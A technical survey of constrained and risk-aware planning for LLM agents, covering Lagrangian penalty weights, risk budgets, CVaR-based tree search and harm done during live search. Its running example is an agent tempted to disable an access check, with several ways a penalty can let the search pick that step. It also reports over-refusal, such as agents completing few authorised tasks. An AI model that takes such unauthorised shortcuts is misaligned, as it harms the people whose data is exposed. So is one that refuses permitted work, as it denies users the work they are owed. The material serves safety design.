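Designers may find it hard to say how much task success a unit of harm is worth. It can be easier to decide how much risk is acceptable on average and let a procedure find λ. With b as the risk budget, the problem becomes

maximise E[task value], subject to E[risk cost] ≤ b

where E means the average over many runs. The Lagrangian method, a standard technique for optimising under a constraint, replaces this with a single score:

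E[task value] − λ · (E[risk cost] − b)

The procedure finds the best behaviour for the current penalty weight λ, measures its average risk, and raises λ if the risk exceeds the limit. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) does this in two loops, a fast one that improves the agent's behaviour and a slow one that increases λ until the agent meets the limit. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains language models with a similar rule. Lee and colleagues' planner adjusts λ inside the search tree.

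According to *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), researchers usually apply the limit to expected cost, which is an average, because neural networks are hard to train when every possible response has to stay under the threshold.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi et al., 2026) tunes λ without retraining the language model. It applies best-of-N selection to chat responses, drawing N responses and keeping the one with the highest r − λc, where r is one model's score for helpfulness and c is another model's score for harm.

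To find λ, the team samples responses to a small set of calibration prompts. It then calculates the average harm of an idealised selector that picks response y with probability proportional to

p(y) · exp( (r(y) − λ·c(y)) / β )

where p(y) is the language model's own probability of writing y, and β limits how far the selector can move away from the model's usual behaviour. The selector's average harm never rises as λ increases. If harm is over budget at one value of λ, the right value must be larger, so a binary search finds it quickly.

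The results for a small Llama model choosing among 20 responses show how λ changes as the budget tightens. Lower numbers on the harm scale mean less harm, and they can be negative.

| Budget for average harm | Tuned λ | Average harm measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5.00 | none exists | – |

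The procedure met every feasible budget. At a budget of −3.00, the model was already under budget, so it needed no penalty. Tightening the budget from −4.25 to −4.50 multiplied λ by about ten but reduced measured harm by only 0.14. At −5.00 no λ worked, presumably because even the least harmful of the 20 responses was too harmful on average. The data job with no harmless repair has the same limit.

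The theoretical guarantee applies only to selection among complete responses. Chittepu and colleagues describe the tuned penalty weight λ as a heuristic for decoders that score unfinished text one token at a time. The guarantee doesn't cover tree search either, because tree search also scores unfinished trajectories.

They also warn that λ may be wrong if the calibration prompts differ from those the model sees in use. For an agent, one such difference would be task difficulty. A λ tuned on faults that are easy to repair could be too small for hard ones, where a shortcut offers a larger gain.

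### A plan that no λ selects

Sometimes no penalty weight selects the plan a designer would want. The three plans below are an example, with each plan's task value and risk cost in brackets.

| λ | Cautious plan (0.5, 0) | Middle plan (0.6, 0.2) | Risky plan (1.0, 0.5) | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.80 | risky |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | cautious or risky (tie) |
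| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.25 | cautious |

The middle plan beats the cautious one only if λ is below 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5, and it beats the risky one only if λ is above 0.4 / 0.3, or about 1.33. No value of λ meets both conditions, so as λ rises the search switches directly from the risky plan to the cautious one.

A budget of 0.2 for average risk allows the middle plan, which has a task value of 0.6. But an agent that took the risky plan 40% of the time and the cautious plan 60% of the time would also have an average risk of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and its average task value would be 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, so the mixture is better under this budget. If the designer meant that no single run should have a risk above 0.2, the mixture breaks that rule in 40% of runs.

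Mixtures like this are normal in problems with several objectives. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, with K objectives, an optimal trade-off can be a mixture of at most K deterministic policies. This problem has two objectives, and the mixture uses two plans.

A search with a fixed λ does not reliably produce the mixture, because at λ = 1 the cautious and risky plans tie, and an ordinary search breaks the tie the same way every time. Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, call the belief that the right fixed weight solves a constrained problem the "scalarization fallacy". A problem with one fixed reward always has a best policy that makes no random choices, but a constrained problem may require them. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives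 a small example in which the best policy makes a choice with probability 2/3. An ordinary solver using a fixed weight would miss this policy.

Continually adjusting λ can meet a constraint on average while individual runs swing between extremes. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to move while keeping its height under a limit. Averaged over several training runs, learning looked smooth. Within one run, the walker alternated between walking normally, which exceeded the limit, and lying on the ground. Their algorithm damps these swings so that the final policy approaches the constrained optimum, but the constraint still applies to an average.

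Changing the shape of the penalty can make the search choose the middle plan. Suppose the search subtracts λ · max(0, risk − 0.2) from each plan's task value, so that only risk above 0.2 counts. The cautious and middle plans keep their values of 0.5 and 0.6, and the risky plan's value falls to 1.0 − 0.3λ. The search then chooses the middle plan when λ is above about 1.33. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) trains language models with a penalty of this shape but applies it to the average cost, on the grounds that limits on individual responses are too brittle to optimise. Applied to the average, this penalty would still allow the 40% mixture.

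### What too large a penalty costs

In the original data job, the agent would still make the repair even if λ were 1,000, because the repair has no risk. Most useful actions carry some risk. Suppose the repair requires a restart with a risk cost of 0.01, and the agent could instead write a harmless report with a task value of 0.10. Once λ exceeds 0.70 / 0.01 = 70, the agent writes the report and leaves the job broken.

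Chittepu and colleagues measured this effect in chat. Raising λ from the tuned 0.6 to 2.0 made the Llama model's responses less helpful and only marginally less harmful, according to separate models that scored each quality. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the same responses barely differed between λ at 0, 0.6 and 2.0. The team's explanation is that GPT-4o-mini's ratings don't separate the two qualities well, since its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. That is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether people would notice the improvement that λ brought.

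For agents, the best evidence on excessive caution comes from systems that have no explicit λ. *AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) uses matched versions of a tool-use task. In one, the request looks risky but the agent is allowed to carry it out, while in another, the request looks routine but leads to an action the agent isn't allowed to take.

| Model | Completed authorised tasks that looked risky | Blocked unauthorised tasks that looked routine |
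| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, "uncensored" version | 90.2% | 66.4% |

One Qwen model is better at blocking unauthorised tasks and the other is better at completing authorised ones, much as one agent would differ at a high and a low penalty weight λ. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 do not fit that pattern, since Kimi K3 completed twice as many authorised tasks as GPT-5.5 and blocked just as many unauthorised ones. Differences in ability may explain some of the gap.

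Yang and colleagues also trained a module that revises an agent's reasoning before each action, using what the agent has learned so far about the situation. Across ten systems, it raised completion of authorised tasks by an average of 18.2 percentage points and blocking of unauthorised ones by 5.4 points. Changing λ generally improves one of these figures and worsens the other, whereas better information about what the agent is authorised to do can improve both.

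#### A penalty learned as part of the value function

A designer who cares much more about preventing harm than about losing work might accept over-caution and make the penalty enormous. In *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions*, Zhong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study a system that chooses responses in emotional-support conversations. They prove that as the penalty for an unsafe response to a high-risk person grows without bound, the probability of choosing the safe response approaches 1. The proof assumes that the system's value estimates are exact and that it chooses higher-valued responses with higher probability. They present the result as motivation for the design, not as a guarantee.

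The system uses a finite penalty. It learns values for ten strategies, including crisis intervention. When a person is at high risk of self-harm, crisis intervention receives a reward of +4 and any other strategy receives −1. A false alarm receives −2. The network's learned values already include these rewards, so there is no separate λ to adjust afterwards.

The network gave crisis intervention a higher value than any other strategy in 90.8% of 938 high-risk test samples. In the other 9.2% (about 86 samples), an unsafe strategy had a value at least as high. These cases are hard to explain as failures to detect risk, because the network's input included the risk level that human experts had assigned.

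The system chose crisis intervention for only 80.7% of the high-risk samples, and it raised false alarms on 3.05% of normal ones. At the end of training, it still picked a random strategy 10% of the time to explore. If the team left this exploration on during the test, it would explain most of the gap between 90.8% and 80.7%.

Removing the safety reward increased the share of high-risk cases missed by the language model trained on the system's choices from 31% to 64%, while ratings of its strategies rose slightly, from 3.55 to 3.71 out of 5. The system chose among ten strategies and did no tree search, but a search that relied on a similar learned value function could also choose an unsafe action, even when it had information about the risk and the reward favoured safety.

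### Whether safety should have a price

Almost everything an agent does carries some risk. Restarting a job can lose data, and an email can reach the wrong person. A rule that put any reduction in risk ahead of any amount of success would leave the agent unable to work. Any working agent therefore accepts some risk in return for some benefit, and writing that exchange rate down as λ lets people see it and dispute it. Iyer and Babu keep the risk ratings separate from λ for this reason. The ratings describe the tools and anyone can audit them, while each operator chooses a λ to suit its own tolerance for risk and logs it with every run.

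The *reward hypothesis* is a more general form of this position. It holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out the conditions a goal must satisfy for this to be true, without endorsing or rejecting the hypothesis outright.

Goals with limits are a difficulty for the reward hypothesis. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, show that a class of goals that includes constrained ones cannot in general be expressed as one fixed reward. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) adds the practical objection that people often find it easiest to describe what they want as one objective to maximise and others to keep within limits. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, set a separate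 limit for each type of harm, so an agent cannot offset a privacy leak by being especially careful about data loss, as it could if both counted toward one total.

The strongest objection to a risk penalty that a higher chance of success can outweigh is that the agent has no permission to take the shortcut. The access check in the data job protects people who never agreed to give up their privacy for a more reliable job, and raising the shortcut's chance of success from 0.95 to 0.99 gives the agent no more right to take it. Yang and colleagues accordingly define the aim as completing as many authorised tasks as possible while keeping the rate of unsafe actions below a limit, ε. They report task completion and unsafe behaviour separately, so a high score on one cannot hide a poor score on the other.

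If ε is above zero, though, the λ that just meets the risk budget is what economists call a shadow price, the amount of task value the agent gives up for the last unit of risk it avoids. Fixing λ and fixing the budget lead to different behavior when shortcuts become more attractive. With λ fixed at 2, the search starts taking the shortcut once the repair becomes hard enough. With a fixed budget, retuning raises λ instead, and the agent completes fewer tasks.

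For actions the agent has no permission to take, a hard filter works better than a penalty or a limit on average risk. A penalty allows such an action whenever the gain is large enough, and an average limit allows it some of the time. With the filter in place, λ affects only the choice among permitted plans, where some risk is unavoidable and people can reasonably disagree about how much to accept.

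## How risk is added up along a plan and passed back through the tree

The search computes C, the average risk cost in the penalised selection rule, by combining the risks of the steps in each run and then combining the results across runs. Either calculation can hide a danger, even if the risk estimator scored every step correctly.

### Combining the steps of a plan

Suppose each step's score is the probability that it causes an incident, such as exposing the customer table. The search could add the scores, average them, take the highest, or raise an alarm when any score exceeds a threshold, here 0.3. The last column below gives the chance of at least one incident if the steps are independent.

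| Plan | Sum | Mean | Maximum | Alarm at 0.3 | Chance of an incident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 steps at 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | silent | 76% |
| 20 steps, one at 0.8 and the rest at 0 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.80 | raised | 80% |
| 20 steps at 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.04 | silent | 56% |

The 76% is 1 − 0.75⁵. No step in that plan triggers the alarm, and the mean and maximum risk are both 0.25. The mean is even more misleading for the plan with one step at 0.8, where it is only 0.04.

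Using the mean also lets the search lower the penalty by adding harmless steps, even though the dangerous step remains. A four-step plan with one step scored 0.8 and the rest scored 0 has a mean risk of 0.20. If the agent also reads sixteen harmless log files, each a step scored 0, the mean falls to 0.04, and at λ = 2 the penalty falls from 0.40 to 0.08. DreamGuard averages only recent scores, which limits this dilution.

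The sum has no such loophole, and it gives the expected number of incidents. That is the right figure if each incident does separate harm, for instance by exposing another customer. If the first exposure does all the damage, the sum overstates the risk. Five steps at 0.25 add up to 1.25, which cannot be a probability. If the steps are independent, the search can instead add up −ln(1 − p), where p is the risk of a step. The same five steps then total 1.44, and 1 − e^(−1.44) gives the 76% chance of at least one incident.

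When risk is summed along a plan, small false scores on harmless steps add up. If the estimator gives every log read and edit a risk of 0.01, a careful 40-step repair totals 0.40, which is more than a one-step shortcut scored at 0.30. Safe plans are often longer, as they were in the DESPITE household tasks, so this error favours shortcuts.

Steps are often not independent. Suppose the five steps at 0.25 are dangerous only if the table holds customer data, and there is a 25% chance that it does. Then either all five go wrong or none do, so the chance of an incident is 25%, the same as the maximum. Whatever the dependence between steps, the true chance lies between the highest step risk and the sum of the step risks.

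### Combining many simulated runs

Suppose the search has simulated an action 100 times. The action did no harm in 99 runs and caused a disaster with a cost of 50 in the other. The mean cost is 0.5 and the worst case is 50. The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst outcomes. For the worst 5%, which here means five runs, it is 50 / 5 = 10.

The mean and CVaR can lead to different choices. Suppose the action with the rare disaster has a task value of 0.95, and an alternative has a task value of 0.80 and always has a cost of 1. With λ = 0.05, penalising the mean gives values of 0.925 and 0.75, so the search chooses the action with the rare disaster. Penalising CVaR gives 0.45 and 0.75, so the search chooses the alternative.

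Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, define CVaR for a random cost Z and a level α as

CVaR_α(Z) = 1/(1 − α) · ∫ VaR_u(Z) du, with u running from α to 1

where VaR_u(Z), the *value at risk*, is the lowest cost that Z stays at or below with probability at least u. At α = 0.95, the formula averages the worst 5%. Their introduction also gives a shorter version, the average of all costs at or above VaR_α. The two agree when costs vary smoothly, but not in the disaster example. There the value at risk is 0, every run costs at least 0, and the shorter version averages all 100 runs and returns 0.5. A programmer who used it would lose the protection against exactly the kind of rare disaster that CVaR is meant to catch.

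A worst-case penalty treats a one-in-a-million disaster the same as a one-in-a-hundred disaster. It also can only rise as the search adds runs, so an action tried 50 times will tend to look worse than an equally risky one tried five times. MCTS tries promising actions most often, so this bias counts against them.

No rule for combining runs can account for a disaster that never occurred in simulation. In the 20 to 50 runs typical of LLM agents, a disaster with a 1% chance per run has only an 18% to 40% chance of appearing at least once. With 20 runs, the worst 5% is a single run, so CVaR, the average over that 5%, equals the worst case.

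The backup also has to treat the agent's own choices differently from chance. Suppose opening the configuration file in the data job leads to either the repair or the access-check shortcut, and the search has tried each equally often. Averaging gives opening the file a risk of 0.05, although the agent will choose one plan or the other. The backup could instead keep the result of the best choice, but it has to take the task value and the risk from the same plan. If it stored the highest task value and the lowest risk separately, the node would appear to offer a task value of 0.95 at no risk, although neither plan has both.

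### Harm that comes late

Many planners multiply a reward or penalty t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is a little below 1. At γ = 0.9, a penalty twenty steps away keeps only 12% of its size. Suppose the data job passes at step 3 under either plan, and the shortcut causes a leak at step 20. Discounting then cuts the harm's weight relative to the reward to a sixth, so λ = 2 acts like λ = 0.33, well below the 1.5 needed for the search to choose the repair.

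Discounting can even let an agent take more costly actions if it waits first. Parthasarathy and colleagues tested C-MCTS on Rocksample, a standard planning problem in which a rover collects rocks. Each use of the rover's sensor has a cost of 1, the discounted total may not exceed 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. One measurement at the start reaches that limit. After 14 steps, each measurement adds less than 0.5 to the total, so a rover that waits can take two.

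A discount shrinks the weight of late harm, but a depth limit removes it entirely. If the search looks ten steps ahead, harm at step twenty has a weight of zero, whatever λ is. Designers usually address this by estimating the remaining risk at the last state the search reaches. A value function already estimates future task success, but risk needs its own estimate. Designers can also discount risk and task success at different rates. *Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues, 2025) gives costs a separate discount factor, which can be set to 1 so that late harm counts in full.

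### Large penalties and the exploration constant

The exploration term in the selection rule, c·√(ln N(s) / n(s, a)), works only if c suits the spread of the values. The earlier example used c = 0.5 for task values between 0 and 1. If the search has tried the honest repair twice, and one of those runs included a rare accident with a penalty of 50, the repair's average is about −24, roughly 25 below the shortcut. The node would need about e^5000 visits before the exploration bonus closed that gap, so after one bad run the search will in effect never try the repair again.

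Raising c to 25 fixes this, but the search then divides its runs almost evenly between good plans and poor ones. At a node with 20 visits, an action tried ten times has a bonus of about 13.7, so a difference of 0.05 between two harmless plans hardly affects which one the search tries next.

One solution is to rescale the values at each node so that the best action scores 1 and the worst scores 0. This fails if the penalty is already part of the value. Three actions worth 0.80, 0.75 and −50 become 1, 0.999 and 0, which almost erases the difference between the two harmless ones. A better method keeps task value and risk separate, rescales each, and combines them only when choosing an action.

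### Searches that keep a running risk budget

Several algorithms replace the fixed penalty with a limit on risk, and keep track of how much of it remains as the agent acts.

#### RAlph

*Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2020) presents RAlph, an algorithm that limits the probability of ever reaching a failure state, such as a destroyed robot, to at most Δ. At every step, the algorithm does the following:

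1. It runs simulations from the current state, choosing actions by rescaled task value and an exploration bonus. At the edge of the tree, a learned predictor estimates the remaining reward and the probability of a later failure.
2. It solves a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, over the whole tree. The solution gives the probability with which the agent should take each action so as to maximise expected reward while the total probability of failure stays at or below Δ.
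3. It draws the next action from those probabilities, and the agent takes it.
4. It updates Δ by subtracting the risk that belonged to outcomes that did not happen, and dividing by the probability of the outcome that did.

In Brázdil and colleagues' example of the update, the risk limit Δ is 0.6 and the agent survives an action that fails half the time. The failure branch accounted for 0.5 of the 0.6 budget, so the new limit is (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.2. Surviving a risky action does not restore the budget it used, which stops an agent from taking a long series of risks that each look acceptable.

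If no plan fits the risk budget Δ, RAlph raises Δ to the lowest risk available and continues. It therefore always selects an action, as does a penalised search without a stopping option.

On a maze with 1,136 states and a limit of 0.1, RAlph's robot failed in 0.1% of runs. RAMCP, an earlier method without a learned predictor, failed in 65%. In another maze, with the limit at 0, the robot could not walk past a trap without risking a slip into it. After some tuning, RAlph had the robot circle at a safe distance until a random slip carried it past. The method has no formal guarantee, because the risk estimates come from a learned predictor.

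#### Threshold UCT

Threshold UCT, a method from Kurečka and colleagues, limits average cost. Each node stores a *Pareto curve*, the set of trade-offs between cost and reward that no other available plan or mixture of plans improves on. Each task value therefore stays paired with the cost of the plan that achieves it.

With the three plans from the discussion of λ and a risk budget of 0.2, Threshold UCT drops the middle plan from the curve. The nearest remaining points below and above the budget are the cautious plan, with a risk of 0, and the risky plan, with a risk of 0.5. Threshold UCT chooses the risky plan 40% of the time and the cautious plan otherwise, so the average risk is exactly 0.2. No fixed λ reliably produces this mixture.

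A search cycle has these steps.

1. The search moves down the tree, drawing an action at each node from the mixture that fits the remaining budget. An exploration bonus makes rarely tried actions look both cheaper and more rewarding.
2. After each simulated outcome, it updates the budget. If it drew the risky plan above, the budget for that branch becomes 0.5. If it drew the cautious one, it becomes 0.
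3. It adds a new node and estimates its cost and reward by simulation. It also adds a point with zero cost and zero reward, so that one bad simulation does not rule out the branch.
4. In the backup, it combines the curves of the possible outcomes of each action, weighted by their probabilities, and adds the cost and reward of the step. It then merges the curves of all the actions and removes the points that others beat.

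Kurečka and colleagues prove that if some policy meets the cost limit Δ, then for any margin ε > 0, enough simulations will keep the average cost at or below Δ + ε. The theorem does not include a bound on how many simulations are needed.

They also found faults in earlier budget updates. Lee and colleagues' (2018) planner, which adjusts λ inside the tree, could set a budget that no plan met, because its update did not account for which outcome had occurred. RAMCP's budget could grow until it no longer limited anything.

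The hardest test was a traffic model of Manhattan with about 10²¹ states, in which a driver earns rewards for reaching maintenance sites and incurs a cost for arriving late. Threshold UCT kept the measured average cost within the limit in about 74% of configurations, and passed a looser statistical test, with a margin of 0.05, in all of them. Lee and colleagues' planner met the limit more often but earned as little as a tenth of the reward, because it refused almost every request.

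#### C-MCTS

C-MCTS has no λ at run time. For an action t steps into a plan, it cuts off the branch if

cost so far + γᵗ · predicted later cost > limit

Because the rule includes the risk from earlier steps, it catches the five steps at 0.25 each that the alarm missed. With no discount and a total limit of 0.3, the second step would bring the sum to 0.50, so the search would remove that step.

The prediction comes from the safety critic, a group of neural networks that Parthasarathy and colleagues trained beforehand in an accurate simulator. They generated the training data with many values of λ to include states where one action keeps the cost within the limit and another exceeds it. With 1,024 simulated runs per decision, C-MCTS reached a reward of 11.0 on a medium-sized Rocksample problem. Lee and colleagues' planner needed about a million runs to reach 9.83.

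When the networks' predictions for an action differ too much, C-MCTS discards them and keeps the branch, so an unfamiliar action stays in the search because its risk is uncertain. The team tested two limits on this disagreement. At 0.1, the stricter limit, the search discarded most of the predictions and the agent exceeded its cost limit, while at 0.5 the agent stayed within it.

Flaws in training also make the critic less reliable. Violations occurred when it was trained with a shorter planning horizon, because its estimates were based on poorer plans, and when it was trained in a simulator that overstated the accuracy of the rover's sensor by up to 32.5%. Parthasarathy and colleagues sketch a proof that repeated training eventually produces a critic that keeps plans within the limit, but the argument applies only to the simulator used for training.

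### Searches that limit the worst outcomes

All three budgets can still allow a rare disaster. A 1% chance of destroying the robot fits within a limit of 0.1, and a 1% chance of a cost of 50 adds only 0.5 to an average. Zhang, Ghosh and Lan's CVaR-MCTS puts the limit on the average of the worst outcomes instead. For one type of cost, its selection score can be rearranged as

Q(s, a) − λ·(CVaR(s, a) − B) + (β_R − λ·β_C)·√( ln N(s) / (1 + n(s, a)) )

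where B is the remaining risk budget at the node, β_R sets the exploration bonus for reward, and β_C sets a margin that makes rarely tried actions look riskier. Each cycle runs as follows.

1. The search follows the action with the highest score at each node, adds a new node, and simulates a run from there.
2. The backup updates the average reward of each action on the path, along with the CVaR of its simulated costs.
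3. If an action's CVaR is above B, the search raises λ at that node. Otherwise it lowers λ.
4. The search subtracts the estimated CVaR from B.

The rearranged score shows that a large λ also upsets exploration by making the last term negative. This happens once λ exceeds β_R / β_C, or 1 if the two constants are equal, and the search then prefers actions it has already tried often. The budget B is the same for every action at a node, so it affects the ranking only through λ.

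The method's safety guarantee applies once the search has visited every internal node at least

N = 2β_C² · ln(2K/δ) / ( (1 − α)²·ε² )

times, where K is the number of cost types, δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails, and ε is the permitted overshoot. The theorem sets β_C to √2. For one cost, α = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, N is about 148,000 visits per node. A much looser ε of 0.4 still requires about 9,200. An LLM agent that makes 20 to 50 runs in total is nowhere near either figure.

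The companion method, W-MCTS, allows for errors in the estimates by adding a margin to CVaR that shrinks as the search visits a state more often. The margin is proportional to 1/√N(s), where N(s) counts visits to the state rather than to the action. As the formula is written, every action at a node has the same margin, so the margin too can change the ranking only through λ.

| Method, simulated highway driving | Average reward | Average of the worst 10% of costs |
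| --- | --- | --- |
| MCTS without a constraint | 0.414 | 0.695 |
| C-MCTS | 0.535 | 0.563 |
| CVaR-MCTS | 0.763 | 0.298 |
| W-MCTS | 0.836 | 0.236 |

Zhang, Ghosh and Lan report the same order in three other driving scenarios. The unconstrained search earned the least reward of the four methods, although it optimised only reward. Safe driving evidently earned more reward in this simulator, so the results do not show how the methods behave when a dangerous shortcut would earn more.

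CVaR is also hard to back up, because an action's CVaR can't generally be calculated from just the CVaRs of the states it leads to. Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to a harmless state or to one with a 10% chance of a cost of 50. The worst 5% of outcomes average 0 in the first state and 50 in the second, for a mean of 25. But the action has a 5% chance of a cost of 50, so its CVaR is 50. The search therefore has to keep the simulated costs themselves.

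Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*, use a measure that can be computed from one level of the tree to the next, and describe it as the only such risk measure. The *entropic risk* of a cost Z is

(1/β) · ln E[ exp(βZ) ]

where β sets how strongly bad outcomes dominate. For the one-in-a-hundred disaster with a cost of 50, the entropic risk is 0.65 at β = 0.01, 9.1 at β = 0.1 and 45.4 at β = 1, so β moves it from near the mean to near the worst case.

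Their search replaces the average at each node with this measure, and they prove that the estimate at the root converges to the best achievable value. Greater caution slows this convergence. In their analysis of a single choice between actions, the bound on the error grows with exp(2βR), where R is the largest possible cost. At β = 0.1 and R = 50, that factor is about 22,000. Discounting makes the search less cautious deeper in the plan, because the method uses βγʰ instead of β after h steps.

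### Why past harm has to count

Ordinary backup relies on the *Bellman equation*, which sets the value of a state to the immediate reward plus the value of what follows. Past rewards can be ignored because they add the same amount to every option. This is true when the objective is a plain sum of rewards, but not for most other attitudes to risk.

Suppose a company must notify a regulator once more than five customer records leak, and the penalty applies only above five. If the next action exposes three records, it incurs no penalty when one record has already leaked, because the total is four, but it does when four have already leaked, because the total is seven. The system may be in the same state in both cases. A search that scored the leaks of four and three records separately would penalise neither, because each is below the threshold.

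In *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Hayes, Reymond and colleagues (2022) add the return so far, R⁻, to the simulated future return, R⁺. They apply u, a function expressing the attitude to risk, to the total and back up the result, so the search maximises E[u(R⁻ + R⁺)]. They note that u has to be applied before averaging, because someone who has only one chance at a medical treatment does not experience the average outcome.

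Counting what has already happened can make an agent reckless as well as careful. Hayes and colleagues give the example of bankers with a guaranteed salary and a bonus for profits. After a loss, only increasingly risky investments can still earn them the bonus. A capped penalty creates the same incentive, because an agent that has already reached the cap is not penalized for further harm.

Each node therefore has to record the harm so far. LATS nodes hold the whole history, but in a graph that merges routes, the designer has to add a running total to the state. Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* for goals that depend on everywhere an agent has been, such as exploring all the rooms of a building when one doorway could wreck the robot. For such goals, the best choice can depend on the agent's history as well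 as its current state.

### Return distributions in LLM tree search

Tests of the budget and tail-risk methods used formal planning problems and simulators, not language-model agents. Some of those problems have an enormous number of states, but their rules are simple and their costs are defined exactly.

| Method | What it controls | Guarantee | Tested on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAlph | probability of failure | none with the learned predictor | grid mazes, a random walk |
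| Threshold UCT | average cost | near the limit, with enough simulations | grid mazes, Manhattan traffic model |
| C-MCTS | average discounted cost | eventual compliance in the training simulator (sketch) | Rocksample, a grid world |
| CVaR-MCTS and W-MCTS | average of the worst costs | high probability, under stated conditions | a grid world, driving simulator |
| PlanU | nothing; it ranks actions by average return | none | LLM agents on five benchmarks |

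PlanU, by Deng, Deng and colleagues (2025), comes closest to bringing these ideas to LLM agents. It is a tree search in which a language model proposes the actions. For each action, it stores quantiles of the return, such as the values that 10%, 50% and 90% of outcomes fall below, whereas LATS stores only an average.

Deng and colleagues show why this is needed with a choice between two stocks. One always earns 0.9, and the other earns 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. RAP, an earlier LLM tree search, samples its world model's prediction for an action several times and keeps only the most frequent outcome. It therefore values the uncertain stock at 1 and buys it. PlanU learns that the uncertain stock is worth 0.6 on average and buys the other. If a search predicted harm the way RAP predicts profit, it would discard a leak that happened in 40% of outcomes before calculating the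 penalty.

PlanU also did well on longer tasks. On block-stacking problems where each action failed 20% of the time, PlanU with a small Llama model solved 84% of four-step tasks, compared with 55% for RAP and 75% for a version of RAP that used one of Hayes and colleagues' search methods. On WebShop, a simulated online store, PlanU completed 50% of the tasks and LATS completed 30%, but there were only ten.

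All of these tests measured task success rather than harm. Although PlanU stores a distribution, by default it ranks actions by the mean, so a rare disaster has no more influence than in ordinary MCTS. Deng and colleagues mention an alternative that adds the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles to the mean. That would favour actions with more uncertain returns, which helps exploration but is the opposite of caution. A risk-averse version would have to give extra weight to the lowest returns, and harm would have to lower those returns.

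## Harm done while the search is still running

A search on a real system has to execute actions to see where they lead, so a plan can do lasting harm even if the search later rejects it. So far, this report has covered only harm from plans that the search chose.

In the first worked example of the selection rule, the repair had the higher penalised value, but the exploration bonus sent the search to the shortcut next. In a simulation, that visit uses only computing time. On the company's live system, it switches off the access check, and an outsider could read the table before the search backtracks. The search may then return the repair, whose risk penalty is 0, even though the data has leaked.

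Koh and colleagues' search is especially prone to causing harm while it runs, because it executes every action the model proposes and only later scores the resulting state, too late for a penalty in that score to prevent the action. A hard filter that checks each action before execution can prevent harm during the search, provided it detects the harm.

### Small risks over many expansions

Suppose each live expansion has a 0.5% chance of causing irreversible harm, independently of the others. A search that expands 40 nodes with five actions each makes 200 expansions, so the chance of at least one irreversible harm is

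1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The agent therefore has a 63% chance of doing lasting damage before it has settled on a plan. An agent that executed a single five-step plan without searching would have a 2.5% chance. To reduce the risk of the whole search to 1%, the designer would have to cut the risk of each expansion to about 0.005%, a hundredth of its original value.

The penalty weight λ does not appear in this calculation. Raising it helps only if it steers the search away from risky expansions, which requires estimating an action's risk before running it. The total risk is lower if the expansions share a cause of harm, just as it is for the steps of a single plan. It is higher if the search backtracks by resetting and replaying, because each replay repeats the earlier actions.

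### Live systems, copies and world models

A designer can let the search try actions in three kinds of place.

| Where the search tries actions | What remains after it rejects a plan | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Live system | every lasting effect of the executed actions | some effects have no undo |
| Resettable copy | anything that left the copy, such as an email | the copy may lack parts of the real system |
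| World model | nothing outside the model | the predictions may be wrong |

*Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that deleting the later text always restores an agent's context, but only some of the agent's actions on its environment can be undone. LATS returns to an earlier state by pasting in the earlier text, which cannot bring back a file deleted on a live system.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring a system exactly: someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent can write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. Switching off the access check can meet the first two conditions and fail the third. The agent can turn the check back on in a second, but an outsider may already have read the customer table.

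Restoring an old state can also do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, restoring a saved copy erased edits that someone else had made after the agent's change. Merging the versions preserved those edits when they were in a separate paragraph, but someone had to resolve overlapping edits.

Rewinding an agent can repeat the harm. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sends $500, crashes, and restarts from a checkpoint saved before the transfer. It sends the money again with a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a separate payment. In the paper's tests with simulated services, the agent duplicated a completed action in all ten trials that restored a checkpoint and in none of the ten that did not.

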